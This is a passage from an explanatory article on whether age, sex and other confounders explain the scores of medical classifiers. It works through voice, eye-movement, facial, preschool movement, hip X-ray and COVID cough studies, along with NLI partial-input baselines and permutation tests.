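The first network could still have learned some age-related patterns from the full sample. To check, the team trained a new network only on the 129 people aged 60 to 80. Its AUC was 0.798, close to the first network's 0.787. However, 129 people are very few for a model of this size, and the new network's results on the five folds ranged from 0.667 to 0.889.

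The age restriction does not remove the confound with country, because every Canadian in the Parkinson sample was a patient, including 45 of those aged 60 to 80. A network that could recognise a Canadian clinic's microphone, room or local accent would therefore identify more than half of the patients in that age range without detecting the disease. Excluding the Canadians lowered the AUC to 0.726, which Shukla and colleagues consider their least confounded estimate. With 39 patients and 45 controls, its standard error is about 0.056, so the data are compatible with an AUC from roughly 0.62 to 0.84.

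The team formed 28 patient-control pairs, matched for age and sex, from the same 84 people. The network's AUC on these pairs was 0.760, but the confidence interval (0.628 to 0.877) is too wide to show a real improvement over 0.726. The restricted and matched results also reuse predictions from the network trained on the full sample, so only the retrained network provides separate evidence.

For dementia, the team could not separate disease from country. Among people aged 60 to 80, the network's AUC was 0.809, compared with 0.598 for age alone. But 48 of the 50 patients in this group were Canadian and all 45 controls were American, so a classifier that recognised only the country would have scored higher than the network did. The network's AUC is therefore no evidence that it could detect dementia from audio.

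The dataset does not say which site recorded each participant, so even the Parkinson result of 0.726 may reflect differences between the American sites. The team also did not account for medication or disease severity, so the network may work mainly for people with obvious symptoms.

The team also tested the network on an earlier release of the dataset, which included many of the same people but used a different method to convert their recordings into images of sound frequencies. The AUC fell to 0.618. Shukla and colleagues take this as a sign that the network is sensitive to technical details. But the comparison group had also changed. It now included all 381 people without Parkinson disease, most of whom must have had some other condition, since even the later, larger release has only 148 controls. Telling Parkinson disease from other illnesses may be harder than telling it from health.

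### A benchmark to beat

Suppose that voice recordings contain no information about the disease except what they reveal about the speaker's age. The probability of illness would then satisfy:

P(ill | recording, age) = P(ill | age)

The recording adds no information about illness for someone who already knows the speaker's age. Ranking people by P(ill | age) gives the highest possible AUC in this case, and a network given the recordings can beat it only by luck. Therefore, if a task-feature model exceeds the best score achievable from demographics by more than sampling error, it must be using information beyond those demographics.

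The argument depends on using the best demographic model as the baseline. The invented voice company's network, at 0.88, might beat the age rule's 0.85 only because it can distinguish a 62-year-old speaker from an 80-year-old, whom the rule treats the same. A baseline given exact ages might also reach 0.88, which would eliminate the network's lead.

A model can beat the demographic baseline by using information that has nothing to do with the disease. When Shukla and colleagues trained their network on all the speaking tasks instead of the selected eight, its AUC rose to 0.942, compared with 0.875 for age alone. They don't regard this as a better Parkinson test, because they suspect that the pattern of completed and missing tasks revealed people's age and condition. Comparison with a baseline of age and sex can't detect such a leak, or the effect of the Canadian recordings.

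A model that falls short of the benchmark may still have learned something. The full-sample Parkinson network scored below age alone, but combining it with the demographic-only baseline raised the AUC to 0.924. The gain is about what one would expect if the voice contained a separate signal of the strength seen between ages 60 and 80. For two unrelated, normally distributed signals, the combined AUC is:

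AUC = Φ(√(z₁² + z₂²))

Here z₁ and z₂ are the values at which Φ equals the two separate AUCs. An age signal of 0.875 and a voice signal of 0.787 combine to 0.92. With the more cautious voice estimate of 0.726, the combined AUC is 0.90, below the measured 0.924. Some of the measured gain may come from the Canadian recordings, because the 0.924 is for the full sample and the baseline had no information about country.

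Nor does a score below the benchmark clear a model of relying on age. A network has to estimate age from the voice, and its errors reduce its score. Imagine a network that does nothing except estimate age, with errors that have a standard deviation of 12 years. The formula from the previous section then needs an extra term for the errors in both groups:

AUC = Φ((72.3 − 44.8) / √(8.7² + 19.3² + 2 × 12²)) = 0.84

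This is almost exactly the real network's score, and it is below the 0.90 that the same formula gives for true age. From the full-sample results alone, a reader could not tell whether the real network had detected Parkinson disease or was only estimating age imprecisely. The restricted sample separates the two explanations, because among people aged 60 to 80 the imaginary network would have an AUC of about 0.53, whereas the real one reached 0.787.

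### Eye movements and faces

In other studies, the task model beats the baseline or nearly ties with it. In *Microsaccade Dynamics During Visual Fixation as Markers for Parkinson's Disease*, Wang, Tsitsi and colleagues (2026) tried to detect the disease from microsaccades, tiny involuntary eye movements that occur once or twice a second while a person looks at a fixed point. Participants looked at a black dot for eight 15-second periods. The final analysis included 46 patients and 38 controls of similar age. The best model classified 77.4% of them correctly, compared with 63.1% for the same type of model given only age and sex.

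The baseline's score seems to come entirely from sex. About 65% of the patients were men, compared with 39% of the controls. A rule that labels every man a patient and every woman healthy would correctly classify 30 patients and 23 controls, or 53 of 84 people (63.1%). It also reproduces the baseline's published accuracy within each group. Age was little help because the researchers had recruited controls of about the same age as the patients.

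The eye-movement model classified 65 people correctly, 12 more than the baseline. Wang and colleagues did not test this difference. If the two models made their errors independently, it would be borderline statistically significant. The comparison also favors the eye-movement model, because its 77.4% accuracy was the best of ten algorithms, and the team chose that algorithm using the same scores it reported. The other nine classified between 58% and 68% of people correctly, and several did no better than the baseline.

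The team's data cleaning raises a further doubt. The team removed unusually large or fast movements, but set the limits separately for patients and controls. Patients' movements varied more, so their limits were wider, and the same large movement could be kept for a patient but removed for a control. This could make the groups look more different than they are. A clinic could not clean a new person's data this way without already knowing the diagnosis. The demographic-only baseline would score 63.1% with or without this problem, so beating it doesn't rule the problem out.

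Facial expressions and age came much closer to a tie. Jiang, Seyedi and colleagues (2022), in *Automated analysis of facial emotions in subjects with cognitive impairment*, filmed 493 people with a tablet's camera while they looked at pictures, and tried to identify the 256 who had scored 24 or less out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment. They took their features from a network trained to recognise emotions. The network's seven emotion scores gave an AUC of 0.609. The more detailed internal features used to calculate those scores gave 0.657, and age alone gave 0.669.

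Unlike in the voice study, combining age with facial features hardly helped. The AUC was 0.677, which was not a significant improvement over age alone. Adding facial features to years of education did raise the AUC significantly, from 0.642 to 0.698. But faces show age, and the impaired group was about six years older on average, so this gain may partly reflect age. If the team had tested only education as a baseline, the facial features would have looked more useful than they were.

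Jiang and colleagues nevertheless describe the classification in their abstract as largely independent of age. They acknowledge that age may affect both cognition and facial expression, but argue that their classifier's accuracy did not rise or fall with participants' age. This check can't support the claim, because a classifier that called everyone over 70 impaired would be accurate among the youngest participants, few of whom are impaired, and among the oldest, most of whom are. It would be least accurate around 70, so its accuracy could show no overall trend with age even though it used only age.

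A more promising measure from the same recordings was how long people looked at the part of a picture that had changed. The pictures appeared twice, the second time with one object added or removed. Viewing time alone had an AUC of 0.729, and adding the facial features raised it to 0.766. Both are above the 0.669 for age, but the team did not combine viewing time with age, so the study does not show how much viewing time would add for a doctor who already knows the patient's age.

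## What does a baseline near chance rule out?

Suppose the invented voice company starts again and recruits patients and volunteers with the same mix of ages and sexes. Knowing someone's age and sex now does not change the probability that the person is ill. Any score calculated from age and sex alone therefore has the same distribution among patients as among volunteers. A random patient is as likely to outscore a random volunteer as the other way round, so the AUC is 0.5.

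This holds for every formula, from the simple age rule to a neural network. It also holds for a voice network that only estimates people's age and sex from their recordings, provided the disease itself doesn't make them sound older. If the company's network still has an AUC of 0.88, it must be using something besides age and sex. A baseline that is truly at chance therefore rules out a shortcut that uses only those attributes.

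Chance-level accuracy rules out less than chance-level AUC, because accuracy can stay at chance even when a personal attribute has a sizeable link to the illness. If 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women are ill, no rule based on sex can beat the 80% accuracy of calling everyone healthy, since most people of either sex are healthy. Yet men are three times as likely to be ill, and sex alone has an AUC of 0.66.

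Researchers can only measure one algorithm's score on a limited number of people, and that score may be far from the true score of the best possible baseline.

### Fifty-one preschoolers

Kayış and Gedizlioğlu (2026), in *Leveraging point-of-view camera and MediaPipe for objective hyperactivity assessment in preschool ADHD*, tried to detect hyperactivity from children's movements. A teacher wearing camera glasses read a three-minute story to one child at a time, and software tracked how much each part of the child's body moved. The sample was 20 children at risk of hyperactivity and 31 others, all aged four to five. The best of five algorithms, a support vector machine, classified 43 of the 51 correctly (84.3%).

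The team then trained the same type of model on age and sex alone. Its accuracy was 58.8%, slightly below the 60.8% it would have reached by calling every child non-hyperactive. The team reported two AUCs for this baseline, a mean of 0.59 over the five cross-validation folds and a pooled value of 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.58). The mean is above chance and the pooled value is below it, although both come from the same kind of model and the same children.

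The two figures are based on different pairs of children. The researchers calculated the mean by averaging the AUCs from the five folds, and the pooled value by ranking all 51 predictions together. Each fold contained four at-risk children and six or seven others, so only 124 of the 620 possible pairs lie within a fold. The other 496 pairs compare children scored by different versions of the model. If the AUC within folds was about 0.59, the AUC for pairs from different folds must have been about 0.38 to bring the pooled value down to 0.42.

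### How a score falls below chance

Cross-validation can produce an AUC of 0.38 without any signal, because removing people from the training set changes the makeup of the data that remains. Such a score does not necessarily mean that the model learned something and applied it backwards.

The effect is clearest in leave-one-out cross-validation, where each test set is one person. With 50 ill and 50 healthy people, a model that finds nothing useful scores each test person with the share of ill people in its training set. That share is 49 out of 99 when the test person is ill and 50 out of 99 when the test person is healthy, so every healthy person gets a higher score than every ill person, and the pooled AUC is 0. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, prove that this negative link between training and test labels always arises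 in leave-one-out cross-validation. When they trained logistic regressions on random data, the average AUC was 0.23 instead of 0.5.

Larger folds reduce the problem but don't always remove it. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) found pooled AUCs below 0.3 on random data with ten folds. Spreading the two classes evenly over the folds removed much of the bias, but the small differences that remained still caused some. The paper recommends the mean of the fold AUCs, which was unaffected because it never compares scores from different models.

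A demographic attribute can cause the same problem even when the groups are matched on it. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2017) demonstrates this with trial order in a brain-imaging experiment, and the arithmetic is the same for sex. Suppose a study has four pairs, each with one patient and one healthy person. In two pairs the patient is a man and the healthy person a woman, and in the other two it is the reverse, so sex is balanced. If a pair with a male patient is held out for testing, two of the three patients left for training are women. The model therefore learns that women are ill and misclassifies both people in the held-out pair. The equivalent error occurs whichever pair is held out, so the accuracy is 0%.

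In a random sample, an irrelevant feature usually has some correlation with the label by luck. If the correlation is smaller than luck would normally produce, as it is after exact matching, cross-validated accuracy tends to fall below chance (Snoek, Miletić and Scholte, 2018, *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*). A below-chance baseline is therefore usually a sign of a weak signal in a small sample, and reversing its predictions can't be expected to work on new people.

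The at-risk children were spread almost evenly across the preschool folds. If each model had given every child the same score, equal to the share of at-risk children in its training set, the pooled AUC would have been 0.49, so uneven diagnoses explain little of the drop to 0.42. Sex is a more likely cause, because the at-risk boys can still be unevenly spread, and a fold with many of them leaves fewer in the training set. The pooled AUC's confidence interval does not account for any of this, since its formula assumes that one fixed model produced all 51 scores.

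A permutation test would give a better benchmark than 0.5. Researchers shuffle the diagnoses among the children, repeat the whole cross-validation, and do this perhaps a thousand times. The resulting scores show what the procedure produces when age and sex carry no information about diagnosis. In small samples, these scores can vary widely. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* cites simulations in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on two equally likely but uninformative labels.

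### What the sample could have missed

Age barely separates the two groups. The mean was 52.8 months for the at-risk children and 52.6 for the others, which gives an estimated AUC of 0.51. But more of the at-risk children were boys (14 of 20, or 70%, compared with 15 of the other 31, or 48%), so sex alone has an AUC of 0.61 in this sample, close to the baseline's mean fold AUC of 0.59. A rule that labels every boy at risk and every girl not at risk would classify 30 of the 51 children correctly, the same accuracy as the baseline, so the baseline may well be relying on sex.

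Kayış and Gedizlioğlu found no statistically significant sex difference between the groups (p = 0.13), and so report that the groups did not differ in sex. But the 95% confidence interval for the gap in the share of boys runs from about −5 to 48 percentage points, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.47 to 0.74. The data are consistent with sex being either useless or a fairly good predictor of hyperactivity among preschoolers in general.

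Sample size limits any baseline in the same way. With groups of 20 and 31, a baseline using age and sex would give a significant result only about four times in ten if its true AUC were 0.65, which is about as high as age alone reaches among the 55-to-85-year-olds in the Parkinson voice data. The true AUC would have to be about 0.73 for an 80% chance of detection. Other psychiatric measurements have the same problem. *Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* puts the average chance of detecting a real difference in brain activity at only about 10% with samples of 30.

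Kayış and Gedizlioğlu conclude that age and sex have minimal predictive value in their sample and that demographic differences do not drive the movement model's performance. The second claim is well supported, though more by the table of participants than by the baseline. A model that identified boys perfectly from their movements and used no other information would have an AUC of 0.61. The movement model's pooled AUC was 0.83. By the formula for combining two unrelated signals, removing a sex signal with an AUC of 0.61 would reduce the movement model's AUC only to about 0.82.

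The 0.83 is probably somewhat too high for other reasons. It is the score of the best of several algorithms, and the others scored between 0.71 and 0.77. The team also excluded seven children whose psychiatric evaluation disagreed with their teacher's account, and these would have been the hardest to classify. But even 0.71 is higher than a classifier could score from sex alone, so demographics alone are a poor explanation of the result.

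### When sex matters only in combination

The independence argument applies to scores that depend on demographics alone. A classifier that combines sex with something else can depend completely on sex even when sex by itself predicts nothing.

Suppose the voice company recruits 50 ill men, 50 healthy men, 50 ill women and 50 healthy women. It records them at two clinics, one of which has a microphone with a faint hum. By an accident of scheduling, most of the ill men and most of the healthy women go to that clinic:

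| | Ill, with hum | Ill, no hum | Healthy, with hum | Healthy, no hum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| Women | 5 | 45 | 45 | 5 |

Half of the men and half of the women are ill, so the demographic-only baseline has an AUC of 0.5. Half of the recordings with a hum come from ill people, so a baseline built on the hum also has an AUC of 0.5. But a hum usually indicates disease in a man and health in a woman. A network that detects both the hum and the speaker's sex will classify 180 of the 200 people correctly without having learned anything about the disease. If someone altered the recordings to make the men sound like women and the women like men, the same network would classify only 20 people correctly.

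A logistic regression on sex and hum would also miss this if it only gave each a separate weight. To represent a hum whose meaning depends on sex, it needs a third term, the product of the two. Not every such combination is a fault, since laboratories also use different normal ranges for men's and women's blood counts.

### The same problem in language research

Language researchers ran into this problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. If the premise is "Two dogs are running across a field", the hypothesis "The animals are outdoors" follows, "The dogs are asleep" contradicts it, and "The dogs are hungry" is neutral. Nobody should be able to choose the right label from the hypothesis alone.

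Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model to predict the label from the hypothesis alone on ten datasets. On six of them, it did better than always giving the most common label. On the best-known, the Stanford dataset SNLI, it was 69.0% accurate, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. Paid workers had written SNLI's hypotheses to fit assigned labels, and some of the words they used helped predict the label. "Sleeping", for example, was common in contradictions.

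On the other four datasets, the model's accuracy exactly equalled the share of the largest class. That doesn't show the datasets are free of demographic cues. In one of them, the largest class made up 85% of the test cases, so a cue could shift the odds considerably without ever changing the best guess, as with the men and women above.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a cue can predict every label and still be hidden from a baseline that sees only part of the input. They put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, and chose the pairs so that each code word appeared equally often with all three labels. A model that saw only the premise or only the hypothesis could do no better than chance using the code words, while a model that saw both could determine the label every time. The hum and the speaker's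 sex likewise predict the label only in combination.

Feng and colleagues also looked for such cues in the real SNLI data. Their hypothesis-only model had an accuracy of 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the first model's errors. For the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", the added noun was "camera". In the training data, children near cameras were usually smiling, so the model correctly chose "contradiction". Whether this is cheating is debatable, since children do tend to smile for cameras, but the model was given only one word of the premise.

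Later work has mostly accepted the point, but the mistaken inference persists. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020), a survey of ways to find weaknesses in these datasets, repeats the warning that near-chance performance does not guarantee the absence of cues. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) tests how well models answer questions about medical scans without seeing the scans. The models scored 2–10% on open questions and about 25%, the chance level, on multiple-choice ones. The paper takes this as confirmation that the questions require interpretation of the image. The result shows that the wording alone gave those models little help, but the test could not have detected a scanner's mark on the image or a pattern linking certain questions to certain scans.

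A near-chance score also doesn't rule out a higher score from a stronger model given the same partial input. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave language models the answer choices without the questions and found that models which reason before answering scored higher than earlier work had reported. Some of them inferred the missing question from the choices.

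Two other replies concern baselines that succeed, and both distinguish a shortcut that is available from one that a model uses. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected examples that simple models could label from cues. They then rewrote the context to change the correct label, leaving the sentence with the cues unchanged. A model trained on the full text generally used the context. It predicted the new label in 75% to 90% of cases for seven of the eight kinds of edit, but in only 42% when the edit made a neutral hypothesis follow from the premise.

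*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of test by swapping in a premise from an unrelated example and checking whether the model changed its answer. Across ten datasets, it found that reliance on one part of the input depended mainly on the data. Unlike baselines, such tests examine the full model.

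### Attributes, curves and errors

A baseline tests only the attributes it includes. One built on age and sex may score near chance even when income, race or body size predicts the label well. Body size may be such an attribute in the preschool study, whose software measured how far each hand and foot moved. A child with longer limbs covers more distance with the same gesture, and Kayış and Gedizlioğlu acknowledge that they cannot exclude an effect of body size. If the at-risk children's limbs had been one standard deviation longer on average, limb length alone would have had an AUC of about 0.76, and a baseline of age and sex could have missed it. Shortcuts can also be non-demographic. In a study of hip fractures on X-rays, the main shortcut came from hospital details such as the scanner.

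A baseline can also miss an attribute that it does contain, as a single weight for age misses a disease of the young and the old. Matching the average ages of the two groups does not prevent this, and Snoek and colleagues point out that the absence of a significant correlation does not make two variables independent. Readers can look for a warning in the standard deviations. If ages in both groups are normally distributed around the same mean, ranking people by age gives an AUC of 0.5, but ranking them by their distance from the mean gives:

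AUC = (2/π) × arctan(s₁/s₀)

Here s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of age in cases and controls, and the angle is in radians. With standard deviations of 16 years for cases and 8 for controls, the AUC is 0.70. For the preschoolers, whose standard deviations were 3.95 and 3.40 months, the AUC is only 0.55, so a hidden curve of this kind is not much of a concern there.

A baseline at chance does not show that a classifier works equally well for everyone. The baseline does not use the classifier's predictions, so it cannot show whether the classifier makes more errors in one group than another. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women are ill, sex alone predicts illness with an AUC of 0.5, whether the classifier detects 45 of the ill people in each group or 45 of the ill men and 25 of the ill women. Error gaps between groups are a known problem in models that read chest X-rays.

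The movement model detected 16 of the 20 at-risk preschoolers. If the four it missed were all girls, it detected all 14 at-risk boys but only two of the six girls. If they were all boys, it detected all six girls and ten of the 14 boys. The age-and-sex baseline would score the same in both cases. Separate results for boys and girls would show which case is closer to what happened, although six girls are too few to measure a detection rate precisely.

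## Does the task model still work when demographics no longer predict the label?

Researchers choose, weight or shuffle the data so that age and sex carry no more information about the diagnosis than they intend to allow, and then compare scores. If the task-feature model still does well when demographics can't help, it was using something besides age and sex. If its score falls sharply, its success probably depended on them, or on something that came with them, such as the clinic where older patients go. Unlike the baseline's score, such a drop is evidence that the model uses the shortcut.

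### Restricting and matching

Restriction is the simplest method. The invented voice company could score its network only on people over 60, which leaves 90 patients and 20 volunteers. The age rule is then useless, but the patients in this group may still be older than the volunteers, and a baseline that uses exact ages could score above chance, as it did among the 55-to-85-year-olds in the Bridge2AI voice data. A narrower age range reduces this problem but excludes more people.

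Matching gives patients and volunteers the same distribution of the chosen attributes. The company would sort everyone into strata, groups of people who share those attributes, and keep equal numbers of patients and volunteers from each:

| Stratum | Patients | Volunteers | Kept from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| 60 or under | 10 | 80 | 10 |

This leaves 60 of the 200 people, and the standard error of the network's AUC rises from about 0.025 to 0.045. Each further attribute splits the strata again, and many soon contain only patients or only volunteers. Researchers can instead pair each patient with the most similar volunteer across all the attributes, but that volunteer may still be ten years younger.

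A match can be checked by scoring the attributes alone on the matched people. Kafentzis and Arvaniti (2026) did this in *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* for a Swedish collection of 1,246 voice recordings from 68 people, some with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that becomes more common with age. The original publication described the groups as matched on age to within five years, but their mean ages differed by 0.73 standard deviations, which gives age alone an estimated AUC of 0.70. Ten of the 37 controls they analysed were outside the patients' age range. The mistake came from averaging age over recordings instead of people. Because some people had contributed many more recordings than others, this even reversed the apparent direction of the age gap.

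Kafentzis and Arvaniti then repeatedly drew properly matched groups of about two dozen pairs. In these groups, ranking people by age gave an AUC of 0.510, while their best model without age scored 0.717. The voices seem to carry predictive information besides age. However, the confidence interval is wide (0.552 to 0.859), and participants used their own phones, so recording conditions could also have differed. The check used raw ages because a newly trained age model can score below chance in cross-validation, as the preschool baseline did, and make the groups look better matched than they are.

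### Two models for hip fractures

The result can depend on which attributes the baseline includes. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, trained a model on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York hospital system, of which 572 showed a fracture. On 5,970 test images, it had an AUC of 0.78. A model given five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) scored 0.79. A model given details of the hospital process, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, scored 0.89. Adding the image did not improve that score.

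The team kept all 207 test images with fractures and chose a similar number without fractures, matching on more and more variables:

| Test images | Number | AUC of image model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Fractures and random controls | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and gender | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

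The random controls show that cutting the test set to 7% of its size did not itself lower the AUC. Matching on age and gender made almost no difference either. The AUC fell to chance, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, only when the controls were also matched to the fracture patients on symptoms and hospital details. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model had been predicting fractures mainly through these other variables. This was possible, since the same kind of model could identify the scanner from an image almost perfectly.

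A team that checked only demographics would have concluded that this model could detect fractures. The published ages suggest that patients with fractures were about 14 years older than the others, which gives age alone an estimated AUC of 0.68. The image model scored well above that and stayed ahead after matching on age and gender.

The scanners may also explain part of the fall to 0.67. Matching on symptoms also equalised the fracture rate on the two main scanners, probably because hospitals send patients with different symptoms to different departments. Matching on some variables can therefore balance others, so the step at which a score falls doesn't always show the cause.

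Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 both with random controls and after full matching. The Adelaide dataset had about twice as many training images, a fracture rate of 12% instead of 3%, and sharper images cropped to the hip joint, which removed much of what lay outside the patient's body. Fewer variables were available for matching in Adelaide, which made the test easier to pass, but the result shows that a model can still perform well after matching.

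A model that relies on patient details can also mislead a doctor who already knows them. Badgeley and colleagues simulated a doctor who treats the model's output and the patient's details as independent evidence, and so counts some information twice. The simulated doctor had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on the image and the same details together.

### Coughs, symptoms and COVID-19

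During the pandemic, many researchers reported that a neural network could detect COVID-19 from a cough or a short recording of speech. A study for the UK government tested this on 67,842 people, of whom 23,514 had a positive laboratory test. Participants recorded coughs, sharp breaths and a sentence read aloud. With a random split into training and test data, the best network had an AUC of 0.846 on the sentence recordings.

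The researchers then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched on ten-year age band, gender, answers to six questions about symptoms and respiratory conditions, and whether they came from the national testing service or a random population survey. On this set, the network's AUC fell to 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644).

Symptoms probably explain most of this fall. People typically used the testing service because they felt ill, so infected participants were far more likely to have symptoms than uninfected ones. The correlation between symptoms and infection was 0.66. At that correlation, if about half of all participants had symptoms, a single yes-or-no question about symptoms would have an AUC of about 0.85, almost exactly the network's score.

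The researchers published no result for matching on age and gender alone, which would have separated the two causes directly. But they built a third test set to imitate the general population. Infected and uninfected people had the same ages and an equal split of men and women, but 65% of the infected and 20% of the uninfected had symptoms. The symptom question therefore has an AUC of 0.5 + (0.65 − 0.20)/2 = 0.725.

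| Test set | Symptom question, calculated AUC | Audio network, measured AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | about 0.85 | 0.846 |
| Imitated general population, age and gender balanced | 0.725 | 0.733 |
| Matched on age, gender and symptoms | 0.5 | 0.619 |

From the first test set to the second, the network's score falls along with the symptom question's, so demographics can explain little of that drop. Age and gender are balanced in both the second and third sets, so they can't explain the further drop between those two. Demographics may still have contributed a little in the random split, where age, gender and symptoms could all have helped.

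The remaining AUC of 0.619 could come from an effect of the disease on the voice, or from unreported symptoms or recording conditions. Two exploratory analyses pointed towards such unmeasured confounders, but the researchers considered the results inconclusive. In the simulated general population, a model using symptoms and demographics had an AUC of 0.757, and adding the audio raised this to 0.787.

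### Matching the test data or the training data

Badgeley and colleagues matched only the test images and did not retrain the network, so its scores show how well that particular model performed once the other variables no longer helped. Retraining on matched data produces a different model and shows whether a classifier can learn the task without the demographic signal. The retrained model could succeed where the original failed if the data contained signs of the disease that the original had not learned because age was easier to learn.

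In the COVID-19 study, retraining on matched data made little difference. A network trained on 5,198 matched people had an AUC of 0.635 on the matched test set, compared with 0.619 for the original. On matched recordings from a later period, the retrained network did slightly worse than the original, so unbalanced training data alone does not explain the original's low score.

Chyzhyk and colleagues developed a form of cross-validation that matches only the test data and also works for outcomes measured on a scale. Their algorithm starts with the full sample and repeatedly discards four people, favouring those whose combination of confounder and outcome is more common than it would be if the two were unrelated. When a fifth of the sample remains, it becomes the test set, and everyone else goes into the training set. The process repeats for each fold with a different random start. The test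 sets need to differ from one another, but if the confounder and outcome are closely linked, the algorithm may keep choosing the same few people.

One study predicted scores on a reasoning test from brain scans of people aged 18 to 88. Reasoning scores fall with age, and age also shows in the scans. On ordinary test sets, the average error was 4.10 points, against a chance level of 6.05 from models trained on shuffled scores. On test sets where age and reasoning were nearly unrelated, the error rose only slightly, to 4.31, but the shuffled models' error fell to 4.60. The scans' advantage over chance therefore shrank from 1.95 points to 0.29 and was no longer statistically significant. The chance level has to be measured on the same test set as the score, because comparing 4.31 with the earlier 6.05 would have hidden most of this drop.

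Whether to change the training data too depends on where the model will be used. Chyzhyk and colleagues advise against forcing a model to discard a link between a confounder and the label if that link will also exist among its future patients. But if one hospital happened to recruit most of the patients, a model might learn to recognise that hospital's scanner, and then the training data need correcting. Such corrections don't reliably improve predictions. Rao and colleagues trained models on biased samples of brain scans and tested them on balanced ones. One task was to predict a cognitive score, with sex as the confounder, and the other was to predict age, with scanning site as the confounder. Taking both tasks together, no correction method was more accurate than ignoring the confounder.

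*Beyond Global Metrics* (2025) likewise found no improvement in average scores after retraining a voice-disorder detector on data balanced for age and diagnosis. It considers disorder severity and natural ageing of the voice as other explanations for the detector's errors. In the COPD study, leaving age out of the inputs was more useful. On the matched groups, models trained without age had AUCs of 0.665 to 0.717, compared with 0.531 to 0.679 for models trained with it. Kafentzis and Arvaniti's explanation is that a model given age learns less from the voice.

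Researchers can also balance the test set while keeping every training case. *From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025) describes a Parkinson's study with 208 patients, 64% of them men, and 52 controls, 31% of them men. Predicting the diagnosis from sex alone would give an AUC of 0.67 in this sample. The team chose test cases that balanced age, sex, language and diagnosis, and gave the training cases different weights.

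### The cost of retraining on less data

Retraining on matched people leaves less data to learn from, which can lower a score even if the model never used age. A random subset of the same size shows how much of the fall comes from the smaller sample. Brenner, van Alen and colleagues, in *Classification of Parkinson’s Disease from Voice*, made this comparison with data from mPower, a public study in which people with and without Parkinson disease used their iPhones to record themselves. The task was to hold the vowel "aaah". One set of voice features gave these accuracies:

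| Recordings used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, with one person's recordings spread over several folds | 83.2% |
| All, with each person in only one fold | 71.3% |
| Random half | 70.2% |
| Half chosen to balance diagnosis, age and gender | 61.4% |
| Random fifth | 67.8% |
| Fifth chosen to balance diagnosis, age and gender | 56.2% |

The score fell most, by 12 points, when the classifier was prevented from recognising people it had already heard. Training on a random fifth of the data lowered it by only another 3.5 points, while using a balanced fifth instead lowered it by a further 11.6, so the smaller sample explains little of the fall. But the team balanced the diagnoses along with age and gender, which lowers the chance level to about 50%. Some of the 11.6 points may come from that change, and an AUC would have been easier to compare.

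Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues used a stricter mPower subset in *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (2026). It had 452 recordings, with equal numbers of men and women and of patients and controls, and a mean age of about 59.5 for each sex. Classifiers trained on one sex failed to generalise to the other in experiments on balanced subsets of mPower and other collections of held vowels. So equal numbers of men and women don't guarantee that the same features of the voice reveal the disease in both.

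### Shuffling diagnoses within groups

Restricted permutation avoids discarding people. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2018), in *Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health*, applied it to mPower recordings of people walking with a phone, whose motion sensors captured 30 seconds of movement. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort people into groups by their attributes. The team used six: young, middle-aged and senior men, and the same for women.
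2. Shuffle the diagnoses within each group, separately in the training and test data.
3. Train a new model on the shuffled training data and score it on the shuffled test data.
4. Repeat many times and collect the scores.

*Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding in machine learning* (Chaibub Neto, 2018) illustrates the shuffle with 16 people in two groups. Four of the seven people in one group are ill, as are two of the nine in the other. Shuffling the diagnoses within each group keeps these counts the same, so group membership still predicts the diagnosis with an AUC of 0.68. But which members of a group are labeled ill is now random, so a person's gait can help a model predict the label only by revealing their group.

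The shuffled scores therefore show how well the algorithm can do from the group differences alone. If the real score beats nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has learned something beyond those differences. In the walking data, the shuffled AUCs centred on about 0.70, while the models trained on the real diagnoses scored above 0.81. In one of Chaibub Neto's simulations, a classifier had an AUC of about 0.75 although the features contained no sign of the disease. Its score lay in the middle of the shuffled scores, so the test correctly found no evidence that it had learned anything beyond the group differences.

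The team also estimated what the AUC would have been without the link between group and diagnosis:

corrected AUC = 0.5 + (observed AUC − mean shuffled AUC) × (s₀/s₁)

Here s₁ is the standard deviation of the scores after shuffling within groups, and s₀ is the same after shuffling across everyone. Subtraction alone would turn 0.81 into 0.61, while also adjusting for the different spreads gives about 0.66.

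The 0.70 average shows how much the original model could have gained by using age and sex, but it does not directly measure how much the model used them. It comes from new models that had nothing else to learn, whereas the original model also had real signs of disease available and might have relied on age less. Chaibub Neto and colleagues interpret the average more strongly, as the amount of confounding the algorithm has learned.

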